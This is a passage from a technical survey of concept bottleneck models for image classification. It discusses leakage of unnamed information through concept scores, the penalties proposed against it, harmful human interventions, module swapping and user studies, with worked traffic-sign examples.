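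$$\log q(y \mid z) + \beta\sum_j \log q(c_j \mid z_j) - \gamma\sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z_j \mid x)\,\|\,q(z_j \mid c_j)\big),$$

averaged over the training images. The first two terms reward correct labels and correct concepts, as in an ordinary CBM. The third compares two distributions for the representation $z_j$, one computed from the image and one computed from the concept alone. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero only if they are identical, in which case the image has added nothing.

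For a yes/no concept, the second distribution is a normal curve with a variance of 1, centred on 3 if the concept is present and on −3 if it is absent. The first also has a variance of 1, so the penalty is half the squared distance between the two centres. The "red" scores of 0.90 and 0.99 correspond to logits of 2.2 and 4.6. If these were the centres, the penalties would be

$$\tfrac12(2.2-3)^2 = 0.32 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12(4.6-3)^2 = 1.28.$$

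Both fall to zero if the encoder moves both centres to 3, and then the head can no longer tell the signs apart. The random noise in $z_j$ also helps by blurring small differences.

To measure the effect, the researchers left some attributes out of the concept set and estimated what share of the uncertainty about them the representation removed, beyond what the concepts already explained. Each cell below gives this share, then task accuracy. MPI3D, like Shapes3D, consists of simple controlled scenes.

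| Information retained / task accuracy | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | CUB | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 28.1% / 99.9% | 18.1% / 100% | 18.5% / 73.8% | 3.8% / 77.6% | 1.4% / 91.1% |
| Concept embedding model | 43.2% / 100% | 15.8% / 100% | 27.2% / 73.1% | 3.9% / 77.5% | 1.1% / 90.7% |
| Minimal CBM, low $\gamma$ | 10.7% / 92.7% | 2.5% / 100% | 18.0% / 72.4% | 3.4% / 78.3% | 1.0% / 90.6% |
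| Minimal CBM, high $\gamma$ | 0.0% / 24.9% | 0.0% / 30.1% | 17.6% / 70.5% | 2.4% / 73.5% | 0.7% / 88.7% |

A strong penalty eliminated the leak on the artificial scenes, but task accuracy collapsed because the named concepts there contain little information about the task. Concept accuracy fell only slightly, from 96.3% to 95.8% on CUB.

The Shapes3D result for the weak penalty also shows that a low leakage figure can be misleading. The task is to name the object's shape, and the omitted attributes are the floor and wall colours. The model with the weak penalty retained only 2.5% of the information about those colours, yet it named every shape correctly, while a model without leakage gets about 30%. The weakly penalised model must have leaked the shape itself, which this measure did not cover.

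The penalty helped much less on photographs. The improvement on CIFAR-10 is under one percentage point, and on CUB it is about as large as the variation between runs. One likely reason is that when an image leaves the concept in doubt, the expected penalty is lowest at a value between −3 and 3. For example, if the probability that a snow-covered sign is octagonal is 0.2, that value is $0.2 \times 3 + 0.8 \times (-3) = -1.8$. Such intermediate values still carry information about the image.

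### Penalising information about the image

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, add a broader penalty. With $Z$ for the network's features and $\hat{C}$ for the predicted concepts, their aim is to maximise

$$I(Z;\hat{C}) + I(\hat{C};Y) - \beta I(X;\hat{C}).$$

The first two terms become the usual concept and task losses, and the last limits how much the concepts reveal about the image. We can split that last quantity into two parts:

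$$I(X;\hat{C}) = I(C;\hat{C}) + I(X;\hat{C} \mid C).$$

The first part is information about the true concepts, which a designer wants the scores to contain, and the second is the excess. Minimal CBMs penalise the excess for each concept, whereas this method penalises both parts and relies on the concept loss to preserve the first.

Galliamov and colleagues added the penalty to six kinds of CBM. On CUB, species accuracy rose for all six, for example from 70.8% to about 72.7% in an ordinary jointly trained model with soft scores. On AwA2 the results were mixed, and some models became slightly less accurate. The OIS of the jointly trained CUB model fell from 4.69 to 2.00, and its NIS from 66 to 62. With the most predictive half of the concepts missing, the OIS fell only from 16.3 to 13.2.

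These figures are weak evidence of less leakage, because by the same measure the penalised soft model leaked less than the hard, independently trained model (OIS 3.77), which passes only bits to a head trained on true values. It is also unclear whether the penalty worked as intended, since the ordinary models' concepts sometimes contained less information about the image than the penalised models' concepts did. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that the ordinary models had discarded useful information too, but lower leakage scores still did not always come with a lower value of the penalised quantity. Varying $\beta$ gave inconclusive results. The gains in accuracy on CUB are real, but it is not yet clear what explains them.

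### The case for some leakage

All these remedies reduce accuracy when the concept set is incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that concept sets are usually incomplete, since nobody can list and label every concept a task might need. A model without leakage must then be inaccurate, so people are unlikely to use it. The paper concludes that designers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it.

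He calls leakage benign if each concept representation splits into a part $\bar{C}_i$ that an intervention changes and a remainder $R_i$ that it leaves alone, with two conditions:

$$I(Y;R \mid C) \approx I(Y;X \mid C) \quad\text{(sufficiency)},$$
$$I(Y;\bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y;C_i \mid C_{-i}) \quad\text{(localisation)}.$$

Here $R$ is all the remainders together, and the subscript $-i$ means every concept except $i$. Sufficiency means that the remainder supplies whatever the concepts lack. Localisation means that what a concept adds to the prediction is contained in the part that an intervention changes.

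The "red" score of 0.99 or 0.90 is not benign, because someone who confirms that a sign is red overwrites the score and erases the message hidden in it. A separate value that is 1 on yield signs and 0 on no-entry signs would supply the missing half bit and remain after the correction. To meet the second condition exactly, this value would have to be random on the other two signs. If it were 0 there, a value of 1 would also reveal that the sign is not octagonal, and the octagonal score would add only 0.5 bits to the prediction instead of the 0.69 it should.

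To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a full-intervention loss:

$$L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\Big].$$

For each training image, the model sets all concepts to their true values, leaves everything else as it is, and predicts the label again. $L_{\text{int}}$ is the task loss of this second prediction. If the head is flexible enough, the lowest value it can reach is

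$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y;R \mid C).$$

The first term depends only on the data, so reducing the loss increases the information the remainder contains about the label. For the traffic signs, a code hidden in the "red" score leaves the loss at 0.5 bits or more, because the correction removes the code. Putting the same information in a separate value can reduce the loss to zero. The loss therefore favors moving hidden information out of the concept scores, and Marcou and colleagues used the same idea in their residual model.

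This argument proves sufficiency but assumes localisation, meaning that interventions affect only the right part. To explain localisation, Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that using the corrected value is simpler than encoding the same concept again elsewhere. As evidence, he trained a network with this loss but no concept loss, setting some of its neurons to the true concept values during training. Before any correction, those neurons predicted their concepts with a mean AUC of 0.81, so the network had partly learned to encode each concept where the interventions would be made.

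### The test with 22 bird concepts

The main experiment uses CUB with only 22 concepts. The leaky model passes 500 unnamed values alongside the concept scores and trains with a high weight on $L_{\text{int}}$. The baseline is an independently trained CBM with no side channel. The leaky model identified 73.31% of the birds, and the baseline identified 47.61%. Mean concept AUC was almost the same, at 0.937 for the leaky model and 0.939 for the baseline.

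Both heads are linear, so Espinosa Zarlenga also compared their weights. For each species, he took the five largest weights in each model and counted how many belonged to the same concepts. The average was 4.31 out of 5, about the same as the 4.45 for two training runs of the non-leaky model. Without $L_{\text{int}}$, the leaky model shared an average of only 2.01 concepts with the non-leaky one. He concludes that a well-trained leaky model uses the concepts much as a non-leaky one does, and asks why only one of them should count as interpretable.

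Missing concepts explain only part of the gap in accuracy. The side channel probably also makes up for concepts the encoder predicts wrongly, as in Marcou and colleagues' test with 22 bird concepts, so a better encoder might recover much of the gap without any leakage.

The overlap of weights shows that the named concepts kept their relative importance, but not how much of the decision depends on them. The comparison covers only five of the leaky head's 522 inputs. If five concepts contribute 2 points each to a species' score and 500 unnamed values contribute 0.05 each, the concepts add up to 10 points and the unnamed values to 25. The difference in accuracy means that the two models gave different answers for at least a quarter of the birds, although their concept scores were about equally good.

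### Can a reader still reconstruct the decision?

The strongest reason to avoid leakage is that it prevents people from using the concept scores to understand why the model gave its answer. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy concepts such as tumour grade. If the scores also encode whether the cancer has spread, a doctor can't check that part of the reasoning, and correcting a score may alter the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the concept. They advise that a task is not suitable for a concept-based model with the available data if nobody can add the missing concepts.

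Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model, leaky or not, can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete concept set. But explaining why a sign belongs to a class is different from explaining why the model gave a particular output. The concepts in a non-leaky traffic-sign model can't explain why a sign is a yield sign, but a person can fully reconstruct the model's output from them, because it predicts "no entry" for every red sign that is not octagonal and has no digits. The leaky model gives two different answers for the same three concept values, and those values can't explain the difference. The objection therefore stands whenever someone has to account for the model's decision, such as in a medical review.

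He is right, though, that partial explanations have some value, and that a well-trained leaky model scores no worse on the usual measures, including concept accuracy and response to correction. He does not dispute that leakage can make interventions much less effective on unfamiliar kinds of images, or that it may help a model learn shortcuts.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a middle position. It accepts task leakage as useful when the concept set is incomplete and the designer controls the leakage, but it regards leakage between concepts as always undesirable. This distinction is sensible, because information about "octagonal" in the "red" score makes "red" harder to interpret without adding anything the concept set lacks.

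If a designer allows task leakage, a separate side channel is better than soft scores, because she can switch it off and compare the outputs. The interface could then show the user that the named concepts alone give "no entry" and that unnamed evidence changed the answer to "yield". The user wouldn't know what that evidence was, but would know which decisions to check. The designer could collect the images on which the answer changes and look for what they have in common. For the traffic signs, she would find that the signs are triangular and could add "triangular" to the concept set.

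## Testing interventions and module replacement

The leaky traffic-sign model classifies every sign correctly until someone corrects its concepts. A designer can find such faults by correcting the concepts one after another and tracking the task accuracy, or by connecting the head to a different encoder. Both tests give the head values that its own encoder would not have produced.

### Making an intervention curve

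An intervention curve plots task error against the number of corrected concepts. The experimenter measures the error with no corrections, then replaces one concept score for each test image with its true value, recomputes the outputs and measures the error again. She repeats this with another concept each time, keeping the earlier corrections, until every concept has its true value.

The end of the curve shows the head's error when every concept is correct. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) reports that the error fell to 0% on CUB but only to about 29% on SkinCon, a set of skin-disease images with expert concept labels. The CUB result is less impressive than it looks because the corrections came from the majority-vote table, whose 112 attributes together identify the species.

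That table can also make an accurate correction harmful. Most black terns in CUB have black underparts, but a few have white ones. Shin and colleagues found that the model tends to classify these few correctly only when it wrongly scores their underparts as black. A person who enters "white" may therefore change a correct answer to a wrong one.

Interventions can also increase the error when a body part is hidden. In Koh and colleagues' bird experiments, the simulated expert entered 0 for every attribute of a part that the photograph didn't show. To test this rule, Shin and colleagues used only images for which the model had predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. The error rose to more than seven times its starting value. If a black tern's wing is hidden, entering 0 for "black wing" gives the head the same input as a wing of another colour would. An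 interface should let people answer "cannot tell" and, when they do, leave the concept's score unchanged.

### Which concept to correct first

A person who has time for only a few corrections needs to know where to start. The simplest policy is to pick concepts at random. Another is to pick the concept whose score is nearest to 0.5, because the encoder is least certain about it. A third picks the concept whose correction should change the output most:

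$$s_i = (1-\hat{c}_i)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat{y}_{c_i=0}\,\|\,\hat{y}\big) + \hat{c}_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat{y}_{c_i=1}\,\|\,\hat{y}\big).$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the current prediction, the other two predictions are made with concept $i$ set to 0 or 1, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much they differ from the current one. Suppose the original three-sign model scores "red" at 0.50 and "octagonal" at 0.20. The uncertainty policy queries "red", which the head does not use. The expected-change policy gives "red" a value of zero and queries "octagonal".

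On CUB, Shin and colleagues needed 43 random corrections per image to halve the error, but only 12 when they started with the most uncertain concepts. The advantage was smaller when they corrected whole groups of related attributes, where they needed 7 of the 28 groups instead of 11. On SkinCon, expected change was the best practical policy, though its lead over random choice was smaller. Sharing one budget across many images, so that difficult images got more corrections than easy ones, also helped.

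Expected change takes more computation, because the head has to run $2k+2$ times for $k$ concepts, or 226 times for 112 concepts. This rarely matters, since an expert's time costs far more than running a small head. The time the expert needs to judge each concept may matter more. If a doctor can check "swelling" in five seconds but needs a minute to measure joint narrowing, the designer could divide each concept's expected change by the time it takes to check.

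A fixed order is easier to use. For the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues ranked the concepts by how much correcting each one alone improved accuracy on a validation set. A radiologist would then always check the same concepts first, but the order can't adapt to an unusual knee.

A good policy for choosing which concepts to correct can't make up for a head that predicts poorly from true concept values. Shin and colleagues found that corrections generally helped most when the modules were trained independently. On SkinCon, corrections increased the error of sequentially and jointly trained models under every policy.

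### True values that make the output worse

The four-sign model shows how this can happen. Its encoder scores "red" at 0.99 on yield signs and 0.90 on the others, and its head adds $100(\text{red} - 0.945)$ to the score for "yield". All the signs are red, so a person who checks this concept enters 1. The extra term then becomes 5.5 on every sign, the head always predicts "yield", and accuracy falls from 100% to 25%.

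With a smaller weight, the correction causes fewer errors. If the weight is 10 instead of 100, the extra term is 0.45 on yield signs and −0.45 on the others, which is still enough to classify all four correctly. Setting "red" to its true value makes the term 0.55 on every sign. A stop sign still scores 1 for "stop" and only 0.55 for "yield", so it is classified correctly, and so is the speed-limit sign for the same reason. But a no-entry sign scores 1 for "no entry" and 1.55 for "yield", so it is misclassified as a yield sign, and accuracy falls from 100% to 75%.

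The order of corrections determines when the fault appears. Correcting "octagonal" and "has digits" does not affect accuracy, so if "red" is corrected last, accuracy stays at 100% until that step.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, define such damage precisely. Let $R_S$ be the average task loss after someone sets the concepts in $S$ to their true values, leaving any side channel as it was. The intervention harm is

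$$\eta(S) = R_S - R_\varnothing,$$

where $R_\varnothing$ is the loss without corrections. A positive value means that the corrections made the model worse on average. They call it endpoint harm if $S$ contains every concept and partial harm if it contains only some. Partial harm matters more in practice, because few people will check 50 concepts for one image.

### Why the conditions for benign leakage are not enough

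Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for benign leakage are that the side channel supplies what the concepts lack (sufficiency) and that each concept's contribution stays in the part that a correction changes (localisation). Verghese and colleagues prove that a model can satisfy localisation exactly and come arbitrarily close to sufficiency, yet still perform worse when a person corrects it.

Their proof uses one named concept $C$ and one unnamed concept $U$, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. We can take the label to be $Y = C + 3U$ and suppose the encoder gets $C$ wrong on 10% of images. The side channel carries $Z = \hat{C} \oplus U$ rather than $U$ itself, so $Z$ is 1 if the predicted concept and $U$ differ and 0 if they match. The head recovers $U$ by comparing $Z$ with the concept it receives, and outputs $\hat{C} + 3(\hat{C} \oplus Z)$.

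Suppose an image has $C = 1$ and $U = 0$, so the correct label is 1, but the encoder outputs $\hat{C} = 0$.

| | Concept | Side channel | Recovered $U$ | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After correction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The correction fixes $C$ but leaves the side channel unchanged, and the head needed the wrong concept value to use the side channel correctly. This happens whenever the encoder is wrong, so correcting every image raises the mean squared error from 0.1 to 0.9.

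Localisation holds exactly here, because the concept contributes one bit both before and after the correction. Sufficiency falls short by 0.47 bits, and this gap shrinks towards zero as the encoder makes mistakes less often. Replacing the 3 with a larger number can make the harm as large as we like.

That last point is partly a matter of scale, because a larger number also increases the label's variance. The harm in this example is 32% of that variance, and the ratio stays below four times the encoder's error rate however large the number is. The proof shows that the two conditions don't guarantee safe corrections, but in this construction the harm can be severe relative to the label's variance only if the encoder is often wrong.

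### Penalising each harmful step

The full-intervention loss $L_{\text{int}}$ trains a model to do well once every concept is correct, but it places no direct limit on the states in between. Verghese and colleagues add a monotonic loss that covers each step:

$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\ \ell_{S\cup\{i\}} - \ell_S\big)\Big].$$

Here $\ell_S$ is the task loss on one image after correcting the concepts in $S$, and $i$ is the next concept to correct. The penalty is zero if correcting $i$ does not raise the loss. If no step raises the average loss, no set of corrections can be harmful.

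With 50 concepts, there are $2^{50}$ possible sets of corrections, too many to check every step, so training samples a few steps at a time. For each one, it draws a random order of concepts and a random number that are already correct, then compares the loss before and after the next correction. The penalty adjusts the head and the side channel but not the concept predictions, because the encoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by distorting the concept scores.

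The first experiment used artificial data with five named concepts, few enough to test all 120 correction orders. With neither loss, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. $L_{\text{int}}$ eliminated endpoint harm but left some partial harm. Adding $L_{\text{mono}}$ cut the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%, but $L_{\text{mono}}$ alone reduced endpoint harm less than $L_{\text{int}}$ did. Endpoint harm increased as the label depended more on unnamed concepts.

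For the bird experiment, Verghese and colleagues chose 80 sets of 50 CUB attributes, some much more informative about the species than others. They trained three models on each set, each with frozen CLIP features, a linear head and a side channel of 32 values. They took the true values from the labels for individual images, which avoids the problem with majority voting. They then tested the three models on the same 512 random correction orders, or paths.

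| | $L_{\text{int}}$ only | $L_{\text{int}}$ and $L_{\text{mono}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Paths with a harmful state | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Largest partial harm, averaged over models | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Species accuracy | 78.21% | 78.11% |
| Concept error (mean squared) | 0.1558 | 0.1461 |

The models trained with neither loss had an accuracy of 77.94% and a concept error of 0.1410. $L_{\text{mono}}$ therefore made corrections safer while barely reducing accuracy, and it partly reversed the increase in concept error caused by $L_{\text{int}}$.

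Harm was very common in this experiment, but it was also very small. In the 91.2% figure, a path counts as harmful if the average loss rises by more than 0.00000001 at any point along it. The largest rise was 0.0054, which means that the probability given to the correct species typically fell by about half a percent of its value.

The benefit was also small. Correcting all 50 concepts lowered the average loss of the $L_{\text{int}}$ models by only 0.0019, probably because the side channel already supplied most of what the head needed. A head that ignored the concepts would have no harm on any path, so a designer should check that the loss curve falls clearly as well as that it never rises.

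The results are also averaged over images, so a path that shows no harm on average can still make some predictions worse. Random orders may miss the paths that people would follow under a particular policy. Verghese and colleagues also note that some intermediate states are implausible. For example, if the encoder has mistaken a red belly for a rufous one, setting "red belly" to 1 before clearing "rufous belly" gives the bird two belly colours, a combination that may never have appeared in the head's training data. An interface could avoid this by correcting mutually exclusive attributes together.

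### Images unlike the training data

Corrections should help most on images that confuse the encoder but not the expert, such as a noisy X-ray that a doctor can still read. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found that several kinds of leaky model respond poorly to corrections on such images.

In an ordinary CBM that uses probabilities, a correction replaces a concept's probability with 0 or 1. Once someone has corrected every concept, the head receives the same values for a noisy photograph as for a clean one, so the two intervention curves end at the same accuracy. In a concept embedding model, a correction only selects a vector that the encoder has computed from the image. If the image is noisy, that vector may be unlike any the head received in training. A side channel has the same weakness. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage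 poisoning, because the unnamed information that helped on familiar images now harms the prediction.

They propose a minimum standard called bounded intervenability. After any set of corrections, on any kind of image, the model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that uses only the corrected values. For the four signs, the best classifier that uses only the three concepts is 75% accurate. After the corrections, the leaky head with a weight of 100 falls to 25% and fails, while the head with a weight of 10 falls from 100% to exactly 75% and passes. A model can therefore meet this standard and still show intervention harm, so a designer needs to test for both.

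Their own model, MixCEM, gives each concept a pair of fixed vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent". It then adds a residual $r_i(x)$ that depends on the image:

$$v_i^{\pm} = \bar{v}_i^{\pm} + \big(1 - H(\hat{p}_i)\big)\, r_i^{\pm}(x).$$

The entropy $H(\hat{p}_i)$ is 0 bits when the encoder is certain about the concept and 1 bit when the probability is 0.5. The model keeps 92% of the residual at a probability of 0.99 and none at 0.5. For the snow-covered sign, where the probability of "octagonal" is 0.20, it keeps 28%. When the encoder is uncertain, a correction therefore selects something close to a fixed vector, as in an ordinary CBM. Training also rewards the head for predicting the correct label from only the fixed vectors for the true concepts, and it randomly drops residuals so the head learns to work without them.

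The main test added random black and white specks to the images. On a version of AwA2 with only a tenth of its concepts, MixCEM's accuracy after corrections was up to about 48% higher than a concept embedding model's. Other changes, such as blurring, gave similar results. On clean images without corrections, MixCEM was slightly less accurate than the embedding model, scoring 76.5% compared with 76.7% on CUB and 88.7% compared with 90.1% on the reduced version of AwA2.

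MixCEM still fell below the bound on CIFAR-10, whose concept labels came from CLIP. It also relies on the encoder's predictions being uncertain for unfamiliar images. If they are confident but wrong, the gate lets the residual through. And if the noise also hides a concept from the expert, the expert can't correct it.

### When the person is wrong

Most of these experiments take corrections from the dataset, but real experts make mistakes. In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) train a model to decide when to ask a person. Each concept detector can output "present", "absent" or "defer", and if it defers, the final classifier receives the person's answer. The final classifier can also defer, leaving the person to choose the label.

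The ideal rule compares the two error rates. If $\lambda$ is the cost of asking, the model should defer when

$$P(\text{person wrong}) + \lambda < P(\text{model wrong}).$$

Suppose the model gives "octagonal" a well-calibrated probability of 0.20 and so answers "absent", with a 20% chance of being wrong. Asking an expert who errs 5% of the time is worthwhile if the penalty for asking is 0.10, because 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, which is less than 0.20. It is not worthwhile if the penalty is 0.20, which raises the total to 0.25. Learning this rule requires examples of experts' answers, including their mistakes.

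On CUB, Pugnana and colleagues used the annotators' recorded uncertainty about each attribute to simulate people who make mistakes. Letting the model defer concepts to these simulated people gave no significant gain in species accuracy over a version that could defer only the final label. The model can still help by showing people where to look. For one photograph of a sparrow, it deferred five of the 112 concepts, including ones about the underparts, which grass partly covered, and the back, which was hardly visible.

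Deferral worked better for labels when the concepts were incomplete. On a version of CIFAR-10 with 16 concepts, which aren't enough to distinguish a deer from a cat, the model reached 98.4% accuracy when there was no penalty for asking, and still supplied about 82% of the labels itself. With a penalty of 0.5, accuracy dropped to 82.9%. The 98.4% figure is optimistic because the simulated people never made a mistake about a concept.

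### Replacing the encoder

A concept interface should also let an engineer replace one module without retraining the other. For example, she might want a faster encoder, or one that works with a new camera. She can test this as follows:

1. Train the new encoder to the same concept specification, without using the old head.
2. Check each concept score on independent labels.
3. Connect the new encoder to the old head, with the head's weights frozen, and measure task accuracy.
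4. Train a new head on the new encoder's scores as a comparison. If this head does much better than the old one, the old head and the new encoder are using different codes. If both do badly, the new concept scores are probably too poor for the task.

Independent training should make replacement easier. A head trained on true concept values has not adapted to a particular encoder, so it should work with any encoder whose scores are close to the truth. Leakage should make replacement harder, because the specification does not require a new encoder to use the same hidden code.

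Suppose a new encoder for the four signs scores "red" at 0.90 on yield signs and 0.99 on the rest, the reverse of the old one. Every concept is still correct at a threshold of 0.5. But the old head, with its weight of 10 on "red", now classifies yield signs as no-entry signs and vice versa, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. A head trained on true values would score 75% with either encoder if it gave "red" little weight.

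The most direct evidence comes from Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They trained five CBMs on CUB from different random starting points and connected each encoder to the heads of the other four. Species accuracy fell by an average of only 0.49 percentage points. They then trained models on artificial pictures of coloured shapes, with less weight on learning the concepts. These models still classified almost every picture correctly with their own heads, but their accuracy fell to chance with swapped heads.

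The CUB result is encouraging, but the replacements were very similar to the originals. All five encoders had the same architecture, pretrained weights and training images. The concept labels were also determined by species, so the encoders may have learned the same shortcut. A successful swap shows that the modules represent information in the same way, but not that each output represents the concept it is named after. For example, two copies of the "octagonal" module that detects the word "stop" would also be perfectly interchangeable.

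To discourage private codes, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained one encoder together with five heads, hiding a random fifth of the concept scores from each head. A private code then helps only if several heads can use it. A further training stage penalised the heads for relying on concepts that the encoder detected poorly. The method roughly doubled swapped accuracy on the artificial pictures when concept supervision was weak. On CUB, swapping already lowered accuracy so little that there was no room for improvement.

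They trained every model jointly, and there seems to be no published swap test for CBMs with independently trained heads. The closest evidence comes from speech recognition and translation, where *LegoNN* (2022) describes encoders that pass scores over a fixed vocabulary to a decoder. Swapping modules between models with different architectures barely changed performance, whereas ordinary encoder–decoder models failed completely when their modules were swapped. Some of the encoders were trained without a decoder, much like the encoder in an independent CBM. Swaps were more robust when the decoder received only the identities of the most likely vocabulary items, without their exact probabilities. Passing hard bits might likewise make swaps more robust in vision models.

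Vision networks without a shared interface fail when their modules are replaced. *FrankenSplit* (2023) reports that joining the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another gave near 0% accuracy until the combined network was retrained.

### Stating and checking properties

Named concepts also let a designer write down what a module must do. Two rules for the three-sign head might be "never output 'stop' unless the sign is octagonal" and "never output 'stop' unless the sign is red". With hard bits, the head has only eight possible inputs, so she can test them all. The head satisfies the first rule but breaks the second, because it outputs "stop" for a blue octagon. With 112 concepts she can't test every input, but for a linear head she can calculate the worst case by setting each remaining bit to whichever value most favours breaking the rule.

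If a network has no concept interface, a designer must first translate its activations into concepts. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) do this with CLIP, building on a method that Mangal and colleagues proposed in 2024. They fit a linear map from the network's activations to CLIP's image vectors. To represent a concept, they average CLIP's vectors for several captions that mention it. The concept's strength in an image is the cosine of the angle between the concept's vector and the image's mapped vector. A designer could then require, for instance, that "octagonal" be stronger than "triangular" whenever the network answers "stop".

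Canizales and colleagues erase concepts from the activations to find which ones explain a given output. An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that preserves the output when all the others are erased. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the output. Both sets are minimal, meaning that they have no unnecessary members.

Suppose a network answers "stop" if it finds at least two of "octagonal", "red" and "the word stop", and an image shows all three. Erasing any one of them doesn't change the answer, so if we tested the concepts one at a time, none would seem to matter. But any two are enough to keep the answer, and erasing any two changes it, so the method would report all three pairs.

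Checking whether a set of concepts is sufficient normally means trying every combination of the other concepts. With 20 concepts and a set of two, there are $2^{18}$, or 262,144. Canizales and colleagues need only one check, with all the other concepts erased, because they assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the output away from the original answer. They report evidence for this assumption, but some heads would violate it. Suppose a head answers "stop" unless the sign has digits and is not red, and the image shows a red sign with digits. With both concepts erased, the answer is still "stop", but restoring only "has digits" changes it.

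In experiments on three classifiers, a few short explanations covered most of the images examined. For some correctly classified ships, "harbour" alone was sufficient, which would alert an engineer that the network might recognise the harbour and not the ship. However, these results depend on how well CLIP represents each word, and erasing one concept can change the strength of others. Erasing every named concept also leaves some of the activation behind. If the network still gives the same answer, it doesn't need any of the named concepts.

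### Removing an unwanted concept

An expert who finds that a model relies on "harbour" may want to remove the concept. If the model has a linear head, she can delete the concept's weights, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues did, but the remaining weights were trained to work alongside them. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, therefore have an expert inspect the concepts and mark the undesirable ones for removal. They then retrain the model to bring its reasoning into line with the expert's choices. They expect this to be especially useful for automatically discovered concepts, which are more likely to include irrelevant ones but at least make shortcuts visible.

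A retrained model can relearn the same shortcut from other concepts. If every ship in the training images is in a harbour, "crane" and "calm water" together may provide the same information as "harbour". The designer can check this by training a small classifier to predict "harbour" from the remaining concept scores. If the classifier succeeds, she should test the retrained model on images of ships at sea and of harbours without ships. If the model fails on these, she should add such images to the training data.

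## Testing whether people can read and use the interface

An expert must notice an error before removing "harbour" or correcting "octagonal". Simulated interventions skip this step. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) tests a CBM on cancer images and simulates intervention by replacing every wrong concept prediction with its true label. This raised the diagnosis AUC by 0.139 for lung nodules but by only 0.011 for masses. The paper calls for tests in which radiologists choose which concepts to review.

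A user study can measure whether people can tell if a concept is present, whether they can predict the model's output from the concepts, and whether they make better decisions with the interface than without it. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others. A doctor may recognise every sign on a knee X-ray without knowing how the model's head weights them, and someone who can predict the output may still accept it when it is wrong.

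### Recognising concepts

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested 125 online workers on ten photographs of places each. Three groups marked which concepts were present from a list of 8, 16 or 32, while a fourth saw example images for each class instead.

| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of present concepts that people marked | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
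| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Model's output predicted correctly | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

People with longer lists spent less time on each concept, about 1.4 seconds with 32 concepts compared with 2.2 seconds with eight. They also missed more concepts.

The workers then chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, after seeing how often each kind matched the model's predictions. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using at most 32, but their data do not show a threshold there. Recognition fell most between 8 and 16 concepts, and they did not test it with more than 32.

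Later studies have used shorter lists without testing which length is best. One discussed below used six concepts, and another put 22 in a scrolling list. A short list is easier to provide when the head has few effective concepts per class.

Experts can also disagree with each other about concepts. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), clinicians diagnosed skin lesions and selected the characteristics that explained each diagnosis. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between two clinicians' selections for the same image averaged only 0.28. This figure understates how well clinicians agree on what is present, because they selected reasons for their diagnosis rather than everything they saw. But it means a doctor will often see a list of concepts that differs from her own reasons.

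### Predicting the model's output

The workers in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study had four classes to choose from, so guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The researchers used only photographs for which the true concept values led to the model's output, and the interface recalculated the class scores as people marked concepts. The accuracies of about 64% in the table are for the class with the highest score, so the errors came from marking the wrong concepts. The study therefore doesn't show whether people can work out for themselves what a set of concepts implies.

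A more direct test is to show someone the concept values, hide the output and ask what the model will answer. The experimenter then changes one value and asks again. With the three-sign model, wrong predictions after a change to "red" would show that the head does not use colour.

The display can make this task impossible. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) showed each concept as a blue box if the model had detected it and a grey box if not. But the head received graded values, so the same boxes could lead to different answers, as the researchers warned participants in the instructions. Passing binary values to the head instead would avoid this problem.

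### Deciding with six concepts

Bogani and colleagues ran the largest test so far of whether a CBM helps people decide. In one study, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people classified photographs of birds as Le Conte's or Savannah sparrows. Only the second is a vision task, but the two had the same design. Each model had six concepts, three pointing to each class, and each participant worked with one of four levels of support:

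- no support
- the model's label only
- the label and the six concepts
- the label and the six concepts, which the participant could switch on or off to see whether the label changed

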